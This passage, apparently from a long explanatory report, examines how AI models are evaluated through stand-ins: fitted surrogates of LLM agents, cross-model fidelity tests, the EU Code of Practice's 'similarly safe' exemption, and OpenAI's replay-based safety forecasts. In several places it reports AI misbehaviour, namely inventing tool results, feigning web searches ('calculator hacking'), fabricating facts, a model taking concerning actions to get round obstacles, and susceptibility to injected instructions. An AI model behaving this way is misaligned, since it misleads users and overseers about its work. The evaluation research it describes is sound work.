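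Itkin found such a floor in the error for a response curve fitted to DeepSeek's decisions about whether a household should work. The error stayed at about 0.018 as the population grew from 100 to 3,200. The curve for household spending was almost straight, and its error kept shrinking. Itkin had predicted that both errors would shrink and worked out the role of curvature only afterwards, but the formula matched the measured floor without further fitting. The experiment compared a population of fitted agents with a single average agent, so it measured the error from averaging, not the error from replacing DeepSeek with a fitted curve.

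### Results that any policy would produce

A surrogate can reproduce a population's behaviour without representing its agents. In EconAgent, a simulated economy, a GPT agent decides for each household whether to work and how much to spend. The EconAgent paper reported that the simulation reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of economic output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin replaced the decisions about work with coin flips and got −0.998, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working. Matching this correlation is therefore no evidence that a surrogate behaves like GPT.

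The Phillips curve, a relation between unemployment and inflation, was a better test of specificity because it depended on the households' decisions. EconAgent's published correlation was −0.619. A surrogate fitted to DeepSeek's decisions gave −0.665 when the prompt had asked DeepSeek to reason first. Without that request, the correlation was −0.43 with one wording and +0.04 with another. Related models that also reasoned gave −0.78 and −0.84. The result therefore depends on the model and the prompt.

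Even so, the −0.665 figure does not directly test the surrogate's faithfulness, because the surrogate imitated DeepSeek and EconAgent's published result came from GPT agents. The surrogate may match a number produced by GPT and still be wrong about both models. Itkin acknowledges that the original simulations still have to be run with their own models.

The environment sometimes affects a simulation's results more than the agents do. Itkin fitted simple traders to language models' investment decisions and placed them in a small artificial market. Extreme price changes were no more common than in a bell curve when trades moved prices moderately, but the same traders produced many extreme changes when trades moved prices more strongly. A researcher who compared only the final price movements could therefore adjust the market until a poor imitation of the agents appeared to work.

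### Errors that feed back

In a closed loop, an error at one step changes the next input. Itkin uses a standard inequality to show how this can affect a whole run. Let ε be the largest error the surrogate can make in one step from the correct state, and let L be the most by which one step can multiply a difference between two states. If the simulation is already wrong by e, its next error is at most L × e + ε. After T steps from the correct starting state, this gives

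error ≤ ε(L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the limit is T × ε. The table uses ε = 0.01, which could mean an error of one percentage point in the share of seats sold.

| L | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.0995 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.159 | 11.6 |

If L = 0.9, the error stays below 0.1 however long the run lasts, but if L = 1.1, the limit on the error passes 1 after 26 steps and reaches about 11.6 after 50. A share cannot be wrong by more than 1, so a limit above 1 rules nothing out. The actual error might still be small, but the company would have to compare the simulation with real runs to find out.

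Tern's usual policy helps keep errors small. If the simulation puts too many customers on the 9 o'clock boat, the curve will then recommend that boat less often. If the company instead told Tern to recommend whichever boat was more popular, an early mistake could lead to still more bookings on the same boat.

Groups that reach agreement behave in the second way. In a model that Itkin takes from earlier research, an agent that sees other agents' opinions on a two-way choice adopts the majority opinion with probability

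P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the majority's lead, β is the strength of its influence, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If the group is split 55 to 45, m is 0.10. With β = 2, about 60% of the agents will choose the majority opinion next, so the lead grows. With β = 0.5, only about 52.5% will, so the lead shrinks.

Near an even split, each step also multiplies a small error by β. A group moves towards agreement only if β is greater than 1, and in that case small errors grow. A surrogate might therefore correctly predict that a group will agree but be wrong about which opinion it will agree on.

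### Single decisions and populations

Accurate predictions of single decisions don't guarantee an accurate total. Suppose Tern grants 50 of 100 refund requests. One surrogate makes 10 mistakes, all of them predicting refunds that Tern refuses, so its total is 60. Another makes 20 mistakes, 10 in each direction, so its total is correct. The second would be better for setting a refund budget, but worse for telling individual customers what to expect.

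Guan and colleagues found the same problem while training the network for their billion-agent simulation. They measured its accuracy on single decisions with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases with false alarms. On the topic of building a city on Mars, the version with the highest F1 score, 0.843, gave an estimate of how often a conversation changes someone's opinion that was off by 7.14 percentage points. A later version scored 0.835, but its estimate was off by only 2.48 points. On another topic, five kinds of surrogate scored between 0.75 and 0.77, but the errors in their estimates ranged from 8.6 to 19.4 points.

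One possible cause is that some surrogates always choose the most likely outcome. If Gemini changes its opinion in 30% of conversations of a certain kind, the most likely outcome is no change, so a table that stores only this outcome will record no changes. Guan and colleagues suggest that a small language model that samples its answers could reproduce the variation better.

They chose the surrogate by keeping the versions with the best F1 scores and then picking the one with the most accurate rate of change. They also used it to replace 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the language-model calls in a network of 10,000 agents. The opinion curves had similar turning points and ended in similar places. This is useful evidence that the surrogate reproduces the broad pattern, but they give no numerical limit on the difference between the curves.

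Five runs with a billion agents varied by less than 0.01% of their average at every step, so the random choice of speakers made little difference at that scale. All five runs used the same surrogate, so any bias in its decisions would have appeared in each of them, and a larger population would make the forecast more repeatable without making it more accurate.

Itkin's follow-up study, *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), used 9,455 published runs in which 32 agents influenced one another's opinions. Knowing the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of its next opinion in all 16 settings. It also improved group forecasts on new questions overall, but the benefit depended on factors such as whether the network was also new. Better predictions of single decisions can lower the maximum possible error of a group forecast without lowering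 its actual error.

The follow-up also shows the value of new test questions. Earlier experiments had suggested that adding agents' past opinions had opposite effects on forecasts for two language models. When Itkin repeated the test with 24 new statements, forecasting from the initial state, the contrast did not reappear. For Qwen, one of the two models, past opinions helped once the surrogate had seen three rounds of a run, but an even simpler model fitted to those rounds did better.

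A simulation can match a population's overall behaviour while predicting its individual members poorly. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) used language models as stand-ins for people in a repeated cooperation game. The simulated group reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later stabilisation, but not the distribution of individual behaviour or the way people adapted their decisions. The study simulated people, but a similar mismatch could arise when a formula replaces a language model.

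### Questions a fitted surrogate can answer

A tested surrogate is useful for questions about totals and trends when the original agent's choices depend on a few measured inputs. The ferry company could use its curve to estimate how full the boats would be with 500 customers instead of 1,000, or how delayed seat figures would affect bookings. The company would need to check the results against some runs with Tern, especially if the new conditions led to states its queries had not covered.

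Researchers may also learn something about the agent from the fitted numbers. Itkin found that GPT-4o responded less strongly to a small majority as the list of opinions grew longer, and estimated that it would stop reaching agreement in groups of about 900. Giving GPT-4o the total for each opinion removed the decline, so difficulty reading a long list could explain the limit better than reluctance to follow the majority. The totals also made the prompt longer, which could itself have changed the answers, but a separate test that only asked which opinion was more common supported the same explanation.

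The surrogate cannot be used to study inputs or actions that its makers left out. The ferry company's curve has no input for whether a customer uses a wheelchair, so it cannot predict whether Tern will recommend a boat with a lift. It has only two possible outputs, so if Tern occasionally invents a 10 o'clock boat, the curve could not reproduce the mistake even if Tern made it in response to one of the queries. The curve also cannot show how the network inside Tern arrives at its choice.

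Repeating the queries after each change to Tern is easy when the recommendation depends on a single number. If it depended on five numbers, each tested at five levels, a complete grid would have 3,125 combinations, and asking about each one 50 times would take 156,250 calls.

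## Judging one model by tests on another

The ferry company could study a model that already exists instead of fitting a surrogate to Tern. Researchers often have to do this, because they need a network's weights to find out how it arrives at an answer, and most leading developers keep theirs secret. Academics therefore study open models, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that the results also hold for closed ones. Developers make a similar inference when they rely partly on one model's safety assessment to release another.

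*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one model's behaviour reveals about another's. The researchers work at Meta, whose Llama models are among those they compared. Their surrogates were ordinary models that nobody had adapted to the target, unlike a formula fitted to an agent's choices. They checked whether two models give similar answers, whether the same parts of the input drive those answers, and whether the networks respond alike internally.

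### Log-odds and removed sentences

The tests use questions with a few fixed answers, such as "true" and "false". Some companies' APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. From these, the researchers calculate the log-odds:

ℓ = ln P(true) − ln P(false)

The log-odds are 0 if the model considers both answers equally likely, positive if it favours "true" and negative if it favours "false". To find out what drives an answer, the researchers remove one sentence at a time and ask again. The effect of sentence i is

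Δℓᵢ = ℓ(whole prompt) − ℓ(prompt without sentence i)

Suppose an open and a closed model both read three sentences from a ferry company's website and answer "Can a passenger bring a dog?" The probabilities are invented.

| Text | Open model: true / false | Effect of the missing sentence | Closed model: true / false | Effect of the missing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 90% / 5% | – | 90% / 5% | – |
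| Without "Pets may travel on the outer deck" | 40% / 40% | 2.89 | 88% / 8% | 0.49 |
| Without "Guide dogs may also enter the lounges" | 88% / 8% | 0.49 | 40% / 40% | 2.89 |
| Without "The crossing takes two hours" | 90% / 5% | 0 | 90% / 5% | 0 |

Given the whole text, both models have log-odds of ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. But the open model relies on the sentence about pets and the closed model on the one about guide dogs, so the r² between the two columns of effects is about 0.04. If the company deleted the sentence about guide dogs, the open model would still say yes but the closed model would no longer favour either answer, which someone who had studied only the open model would not expect.

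Log-odds also have a simple connection to the inside of the network. The last layer produces a list of numbers, z, and the model scores each possible token by combining z with that token's own list of weights. Converting a score into a probability requires a total over the whole vocabulary, which an outsider who sees only a few tokens cannot calculate. The total is the same for every token, however, so it cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another. The log-odds therefore depend only on how far z points in one direction, v, which is the difference between the weights for "true" and those for "false". The effect of a removal is

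Δℓ = (size of the change in z) × (length of v) × cos(angle between the change and v)

A removal can change z a lot without affecting the answer if the change is at right angles to v. With an open model, researchers can measure the size and direction of the change separately. They can also read the attention weights, which show how strongly the network uses each earlier token when it computes the next one.

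### Eleven models and 27,516 removals

The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage. Chlenski and colleagues divided the instructions, passages and questions into 27,516 segments and removed them one at a time. They tested four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which form 55 pairs. They ran five of the open models on their own hardware, where they could also measure internal responses, and used APIs for the other six models.

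| Comparison between two models | Pairs | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | All 55 | 0.718 |
| Effects of removing each segment | All 55 | 0.451 |
| Average attention to each segment | 10 pairs of open models | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change after a removal | 10 pairs of open models | 0.843 |
| Direction of the internal change, relative to v | 10 pairs of open models | 0.201 |
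| One model's attention and the other's removal effects | Pairs of open models | 0.005 |

Every pair of models agreed more on answers than on removal effects. Agreement was slightly lower between an open and a closed model, at 0.669 for answers and 0.404 for effects. Models from the same developer agreed only a little more on effects, with a median of 0.489 within a model family and 0.439 across families. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B agreed most, at 0.956 for answers and 0.826 for effects.

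To judge whether 0.451 is high or low, the researchers estimated how much the models would agree if they shared no response to the content. They shuffled one model's effects among segments with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. This left an r² of 0.175, mostly because removing the question moves any model away from its answer. For passage sentences alone, the shuffled figure was 0.017 and the real one 0.404. Random variation between runs would have allowed an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair. Models therefore respond to the same evidence to some extent, but an open model leaves more than half of the variation in another model's effects unexplained. For single words, the median r² fell to 0.168.

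The attention results suggest that similar internal patterns are weak evidence of a common mechanism. Two open models attend to nearly the same segments, yet one model's attention hardly predicts which segments change the other's answer. This is partly because attention is never negative, while a sentence can push the answer either way. But even when the researchers ignored the direction of the effects, average attention explained only about 20% of the variation in the size of the effects, and about 14% for passage sentences.

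Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion", meaning that measurements that require the weights agree well between models but are weak evidence about causes, while removals can be done through an API. The description fits attention better than it fits the size of the internal change. Over all segments, the size of one model's internal change explained 10.8% of the variation in the size of another's removal effects, but for passage sentences it explained 42.5%. The standing instructions lowered the first figure, because removing part of them changes the network's state a lot but the answer very little.

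### Holding the correct answer fixed

According to the paper's abstract, models agreeing on the answer "often disagree on why". The comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 exaggerates this disagreement, because the two figures measure agreement on different scales. If two models are usually right, both have positive log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false". Their answers form two clusters, which produces a high r² even if the models' confidence is unrelated within each cluster. Removal effects are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so this clustering doesn't raise their r².

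The r² between Llama 3 8B's answers and GPT-4o's was 0.66 over all questions. Among questions with the same correct answer, it fell to 0.42 for one answer and 0.35 for the other. It also fell across all pairs of models.

| Questions | Answers: median r² | Removal effects: median r² |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
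| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

In the last two rows, the models are more alike in what drives their answers than in how confident they are. This shows that the original gap came largely from agreement on which answer was correct. It doesn't prove that causes generally match better than answers, because those rows include only log-odds on one side of zero, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation.

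The most important finding for a stand-in is that agreement on causes stays between about 0.4 and 0.6 however one divides the questions. Comparing answers takes less work than comparing removal effects and is still a good way to choose among surrogates, since the two methods ranked the 55 pairs in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But even the best available surrogate may be inadequate, and agreement on answers does not show whether it is.

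### When an open model finds the deciding sentence

An average over thousands of questions mixes those where a surrogate explains the target well with those where it fails, so Chlenski and colleagues examined how well Qwen 2.5 14B explains GPT-4o on each question. They measured Qwen's "support", meaning how strongly the most helpful sentence in the passage favoured Qwen's own answer. They then checked whether the sentence with the largest effect on Qwen also had the largest effect on GPT-4o.

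In the third of questions with the highest support, the two models had the same top sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. In that top third, guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question, 63%. Five other models reached through APIs gave similar results, with matches of 76% to 86% in the top third and 43% to 53% elsewhere.

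This is useful because someone can calculate support without access to the target. Qwen's confidence could not replace support as a guide. Qwen matched the target's top sentence no better on the questions it was most certain about, because a model can be sure of an answer without relying on any one sentence.

The method works best when the passage states the answer. Qwen had answered "true" to most of the high-support questions. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which removing sentences cannot test. Qwen was also a poor guide to the other models' mistakes. When one of them was wrong and Qwen was right, the two shared a top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. That rose to between 66% and 80% when Qwen made the same mistake, but someone investigating a closed model's errors cannot assume the open model will share them.

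### Changing the instructions

Besides removing sentences, the researchers replaced the instructions that precede the question with ten alternatives written by a prompt-optimisation program. The eleven models had to decide whether one statement followed from another in 400 difficult cases. The new instructions brought the models' answers closer together, raising the average r² from 0.385 to 0.480. But the r² between the changes in their log-odds was only 0.092, so knowing which cases shifted in one model was little help in predicting which would shift in another.

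Even two models from the same company could react differently to new instructions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave very similar answers under the new instructions (r² of 0.840), but the changes from their previous answers were only weakly related (r² of 0.095). A ferry company that tried a new instruction on GPT-4o would therefore have learned little about which customers would get a different answer from GPT-4.1.

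Tests on the surrogate might still have shown whether the target's refusals would rise on average, since r² does not measure the average change. But instructions that a program had tuned for one model lowered the accuracy of other models by an average of 1.4 percentage points, so the best instructions for a surrogate may not be the best for its target.

### What the method leaves out

Chlenski and colleagues studied only questions with fixed answers, while most people use language models for open-ended writing. They also note that removing a sentence can produce unnatural text, which has side effects. The method, they add, identifies which evidence matters but not how the network processes it. The figures also depend on the task. On WinoGrande, in which a model chooses the right word for a gap, median r² was 0.224 for answers and 0.152 for removal effects.

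The researchers excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs return no log probabilities. The closed models in the study are all older, so it provides no direct evidence about today's leading models. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on those models as long as companies withhold the probabilities.

Missing probabilities also affected the results for models that the study did include. An API returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so "false" could be missing from the list when a model was almost certain of "true". The researchers left such cases out of the BoolQ comparison. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, this removed about a quarter of the segments, the ones on which the model was most confident.

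A fidelity figure can also go out of date. Gemini gave identical results in five repeated runs, but those results correlated at only 0.925 with removal effects that the researchers had collected about two months earlier. The paper attributes such shifts to changes in the hosted services. It also discloses that language models wrote most of the two appendices containing the repeat runs, the analysis by correct answer and the question-by-question study, and that people then checked and edited the text.

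### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer has the weights and test records of all its own models, so it is much better placed than an outsider to judge one by another. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary and includes the Model Documentation Form, allows developers to do this in its safety and security chapter. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and xAI signed only this chapter.

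The chapter covers what the AI Act calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. It requires every signatory to consider four: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A signatory normally fully assesses these and any other systemic risks it identifies, but it can do less if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

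The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The signatory knows enough about its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a signatory's own models, and for others only if the signatory has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
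- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three more:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The signatory may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
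- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The comparison applies to one risk at a time. Suppose a reference model scores 70 on general ability, 60 on biology and 45 on hacking, and a new model scores 68, 59 and 53. The new model might count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. In these comparisons, the Code uses "model" to mean a single version, so a signatory must consider the difference before applying the result to a version with different tools or weaker safeguards.

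Meeting the conditions reduces four duties.

| Duty | Usual requirement | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| External tests before release | Qualified independent evaluators test the model for the risk, if the signatory can find any | The signatory need not appoint them for that risk |
| Access after release | Independent evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | The signatory need not provide this for that risk |
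| Regular updates | The AI Office gets a new report at least every six months on a signatory's most capable models | The signatory may skip these if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publication | The signatory publishes a summary of its report where this is needed to assess or reduce risks | The signatory need not publish one |

The signatory still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. It also has to update the report if something undermines its case for release. The exemptions therefore mostly reduce scrutiny by people outside both the company and the AI Office. This is a weakness, because independent evaluators with access to the new model would be well placed to notice a difference the developer had missed.

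The Code requires a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. Measurement error can be large in a small test. If two models each answer 200 separate questions and score 60% and 58%, the margin of error for the difference is almost 10 percentage points, so the model with the lower score could easily be the more capable one. Giving both models the same questions reduces the error, as does using more questions, but "lower than or equal to" means little unless the margin of error is calculated.

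If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. During that time, the second model can stay on the market even though the reason for exempting it no longer holds.

A model that used the exemption probably cannot serve as the next reference, because a reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. This interpretation would prevent a developer from building a chain of models in which minor increases in capability eventually added up to a major one.

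### How system cards rely on another model

The simplest case is one set of weights with two settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, using parallel computation when it answers. OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Mowshowitz considers this approach fine in most cases.

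Extra computation may affect a model's abilities more than its behaviour. Suppose GPT-5.5 solved a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. If Pro made eight independent attempts and could recognise a correct one, it would succeed about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83). OpenAI does not say that Pro works this way, but the calculation shows how two systems with identical weights could get very different results on a test of dangerous abilities. The argument therefore depends on OpenAI's exception for such cases.

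Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic reports how Mythos 5 "(and by extension Fable 5)" performs in tests of resistance to malicious attacks on agents. The inference is reasonable for answers that the shared model gives, but it does not cover prompts that Fable 5's safeguards pass to Opus 4.8, which has its own results.

Claude Opus 4.8 is a harder case because its assessment relies partly on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.8 card (28 May 2026), Anthropic says its policy requires a published risk analysis if a new model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 is weaker overall than Mythos Preview and that the risk of catastrophe remains low with current safeguards.

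Anthropic tested Opus 4.8's knowledge of biology, its ability to do AI research and its behaviour in simulated situations, rather than simply copying the earlier conclusion. A less capable model can create new risks if more people use it, and Anthropic recognised that the earlier analysis did not cover everything because Opus 4.8 was for general access. The card therefore also considers whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments.

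A less capable model isn't necessarily better behaved. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes it as the best-aligned model the company had released, though the model sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles. Opus 4.8 could have been both less capable and less trustworthy, so Anthropic needed separate evidence about its conduct. It found that Opus 4.8 behaved similarly to Mythos Preview on most measures. But Opus 4.8 was less robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in several tests as an agent, including some in which attackers hid instructions in the material it was reading. According to the card, safeguards closed that gap in practice. The overall assessment of the risk from misaligned behaviour, quoted by Mowshowitz, remained "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview".

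*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Opus 4.8 could inherit Mythos Preview's risk profile only if it were not more capable in any relevant respect. The card reports that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests related to biological and chemical weapons. One measured how well a model could evade the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and the other measured how well it could make predictions about RNA.

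The objection is right that a lower overall ranking doesn't rule out greater ability at one dangerous task. But it weakens Anthropic's conclusion less, because the company had run those tests on Opus 4.8 and could consider the results directly. Under the EU conditions, a signatory would have to show that such increases in ability were minor and did not materially raise the risk. That seems a better standard than comparing overall ability, because an attacker needs only the one ability that improved.

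### What matching scores can establish

Sharing assessments between models saves a lot of work. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Anthropic published cards for Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, with several others in between. If outside evaluators spent a month on every minor release, they would have less time for models with new abilities.

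The case for sharing test results between models is strongest when it rests on a limit to what a model can do. If a developer has shown that a stronger model cannot help someone build a novel weapon, a model that is weaker in every relevant ability should not be able to either. The argument doesn't require the two models to fail for the same reasons, so the findings of Chlenski and colleagues do little to weaken it.

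The argument requires tests of each relevant ability, because a model's scores on related abilities can differ. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos but exploited them much less often. Someone who had tested only how well it found them would have overestimated the danger from Opus 5. If it had instead matched Mythos at exploiting vulnerabilities but found far fewer, the same test would have missed a serious ability.

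Matching scores are much weaker evidence about tendencies, such as when a model refuses. Suppose the March and May snapshots of Tern's model each decline 95 of 100 improper refund requests in a test. The March version declines when the booking record shows that the boat sailed on time. The May version declines when the customer sounds demanding, as nearly all the customers making improper requests in the test did. If a polite customer asks for a refund on a boat that sailed on time, the March version will decline and the May version will pay.

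Removing the line about the sailing from each test case would change the March version's answers but not the May version's, so comparing the effects of the removal could reveal the difference before release. The comparison need not take much computing time. Chlenski and colleagues report that one benchmark took two to four hours for four models on a single graphics processor, though their models were small and the answers short. A developer that wants to apply one model's refusal results to another could run such a comparison on its own safety tests and publish the result with the scores.

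The study does not show how often this problem occurs between versions of one model. Most of its pairs combined models from different companies, and the task was reading comprehension, not refusing harmful requests. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models agreed closely on what drove their answers, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 responded very differently to new instructions. The ferry company therefore can't tell from a shared name or developer whether its tests of the March snapshot still apply in May. The company could begin by repeating the refund tests with the tone of each request reversed.

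## Forecasting a release by replaying past conversations

The ferry company could also try the May snapshot on requests that customers have already made. It would take a sample of Tern's past conversations, delete the last reply from each and have the snapshot write a new one. This method simulates only the deployment and uses the real candidate for release, whereas a simulated population of agents replaces the model with a formula.

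OpenAI uses this method, which it calls Deployment Simulation, to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with the rates OpenAI measured after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
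2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades each reply for every known fault, following fixed instructions. The share of faulty replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

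Suppose the ferry company replays 5,000 conversations and the grader finds an improper promise of a refund in 30 of the new replies. The forecast is 0.6%. If the grader later finds such promises in 1.2% of real replies, the forecast was wrong by a factor of 2. Williams and colleagues measure error this way, dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so a forecast of twice the real rate also has an error of 2. To avoid dividing by zero, they estimate each rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of faults in N replies.

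They studied four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the "Thinking" versions that reason in writing before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. Software first removed identifying details. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it leaves out file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. An assistant like Tern would normally reach its model through an API, so OpenAI's forecasts would not cover the ferry company's customers, and the company would have to replay its own records.

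### Twenty faults in GPT-5.4

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, or encouragement of a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to be working in the background. One of these is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web.

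For the main forecast, GPT-5.4 replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.2. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for eight of the 20 faults.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
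| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast gave good warning that false statements about tools would triple. But its figure for calculator hacking was so far below GPT-5.2's rate that a developer would have thought the problem nearly solved, when it was about to triple as well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all the forecasts for three releases, with the largest errors roughly ten times that.

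OpenAI correctly describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the researchers registered only the first set before the release. They registered that set on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day, so the results could not have influenced the forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

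### Comparison with simpler forecasts

OpenAI's system cards report results on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the content faults. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and the challenging prompts predicted whether a fault would become more or less common from one model to the next. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

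Only four of those 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the rest are from the two earlier releases. Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without these cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the prompts in 7 of 10. When small changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. The simulation is still more accurate, but by less than the headline percentages suggest. It also works for faults that have no set of challenging prompts, and across all 20 categories it predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

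The researchers predict whether a rate will rise or fall by comparing the simulated rates of the old and new models, so any error common to both simulations cancels out. The surrogate that overestimated Tern's refusals equally under two sets of instructions was useful for the same reason. Comparing a simulated rate with a real one is riskier. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 implied eight changes by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2's real rates, and only five went in the predicted direction.

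Assuming that fault rates will not change takes even less work than running the simulation. GPT-5.2's real rates predicted GPT-5.4's with a median error of about 1.5, the same as the simulation's. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, but much of that arises because common and rare faults tend to stay that way from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

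The simulation was no better on average than assuming no change, by the score the researchers had registered in advance. That score gives more weight to common faults, so a few of them decided the result. The simulation lost more on its forecast for fabricated facts alone than its final deficit, and gained nearly as much on its forecast for false statements about tools.

The simulation's forecasts were closer than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change has to be wrong by at least that factor in all 11. A developer can't know in advance which categories will change this much. The old rates were closer in six of the other nine categories.

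The simulation estimated rates better than the challenging prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers got this p-value only after seeing the outcomes and correcting an error that had made the prompts look worse, so they say the result should not count as confirmation.

### Where the errors come from

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Apart from chance, any difference between the replayed and real rates must then come from the simulation itself. They also compared these replays with GPT-5.4's replays of GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of using older conversations.

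The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be considerably more accurate, but the researchers need another release to confirm this.

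Relying on old conversations would be a problem even if the simulation were perfect. The rates of many faults varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this. The researchers now think it is better to sample only the most recent conversations. But even recent conversations can't include requests that customers will make only once they discover what the new version can do. If the May version can rebook a whole group at once, for example, more groups will ask it to.

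Each replay also ends after a single reply, so it misses what the model would say once the customer responds. Suppose the March version refused a refund and the May version instead asks, "Which ticket did you buy?" The grader finds no fault with the question, though the May version might have promised the refund in its next message. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but it might for an assistant that asks more questions than its predecessor.

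The comparison with real use can miss the grader's errors, because the same grader produces both rates. Suppose a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader flags all 10 but also 20 good replies. The forecast and the rate measured after release will then match at 30 per 100,000, although both are three times too high.

### Agents with simulated tools

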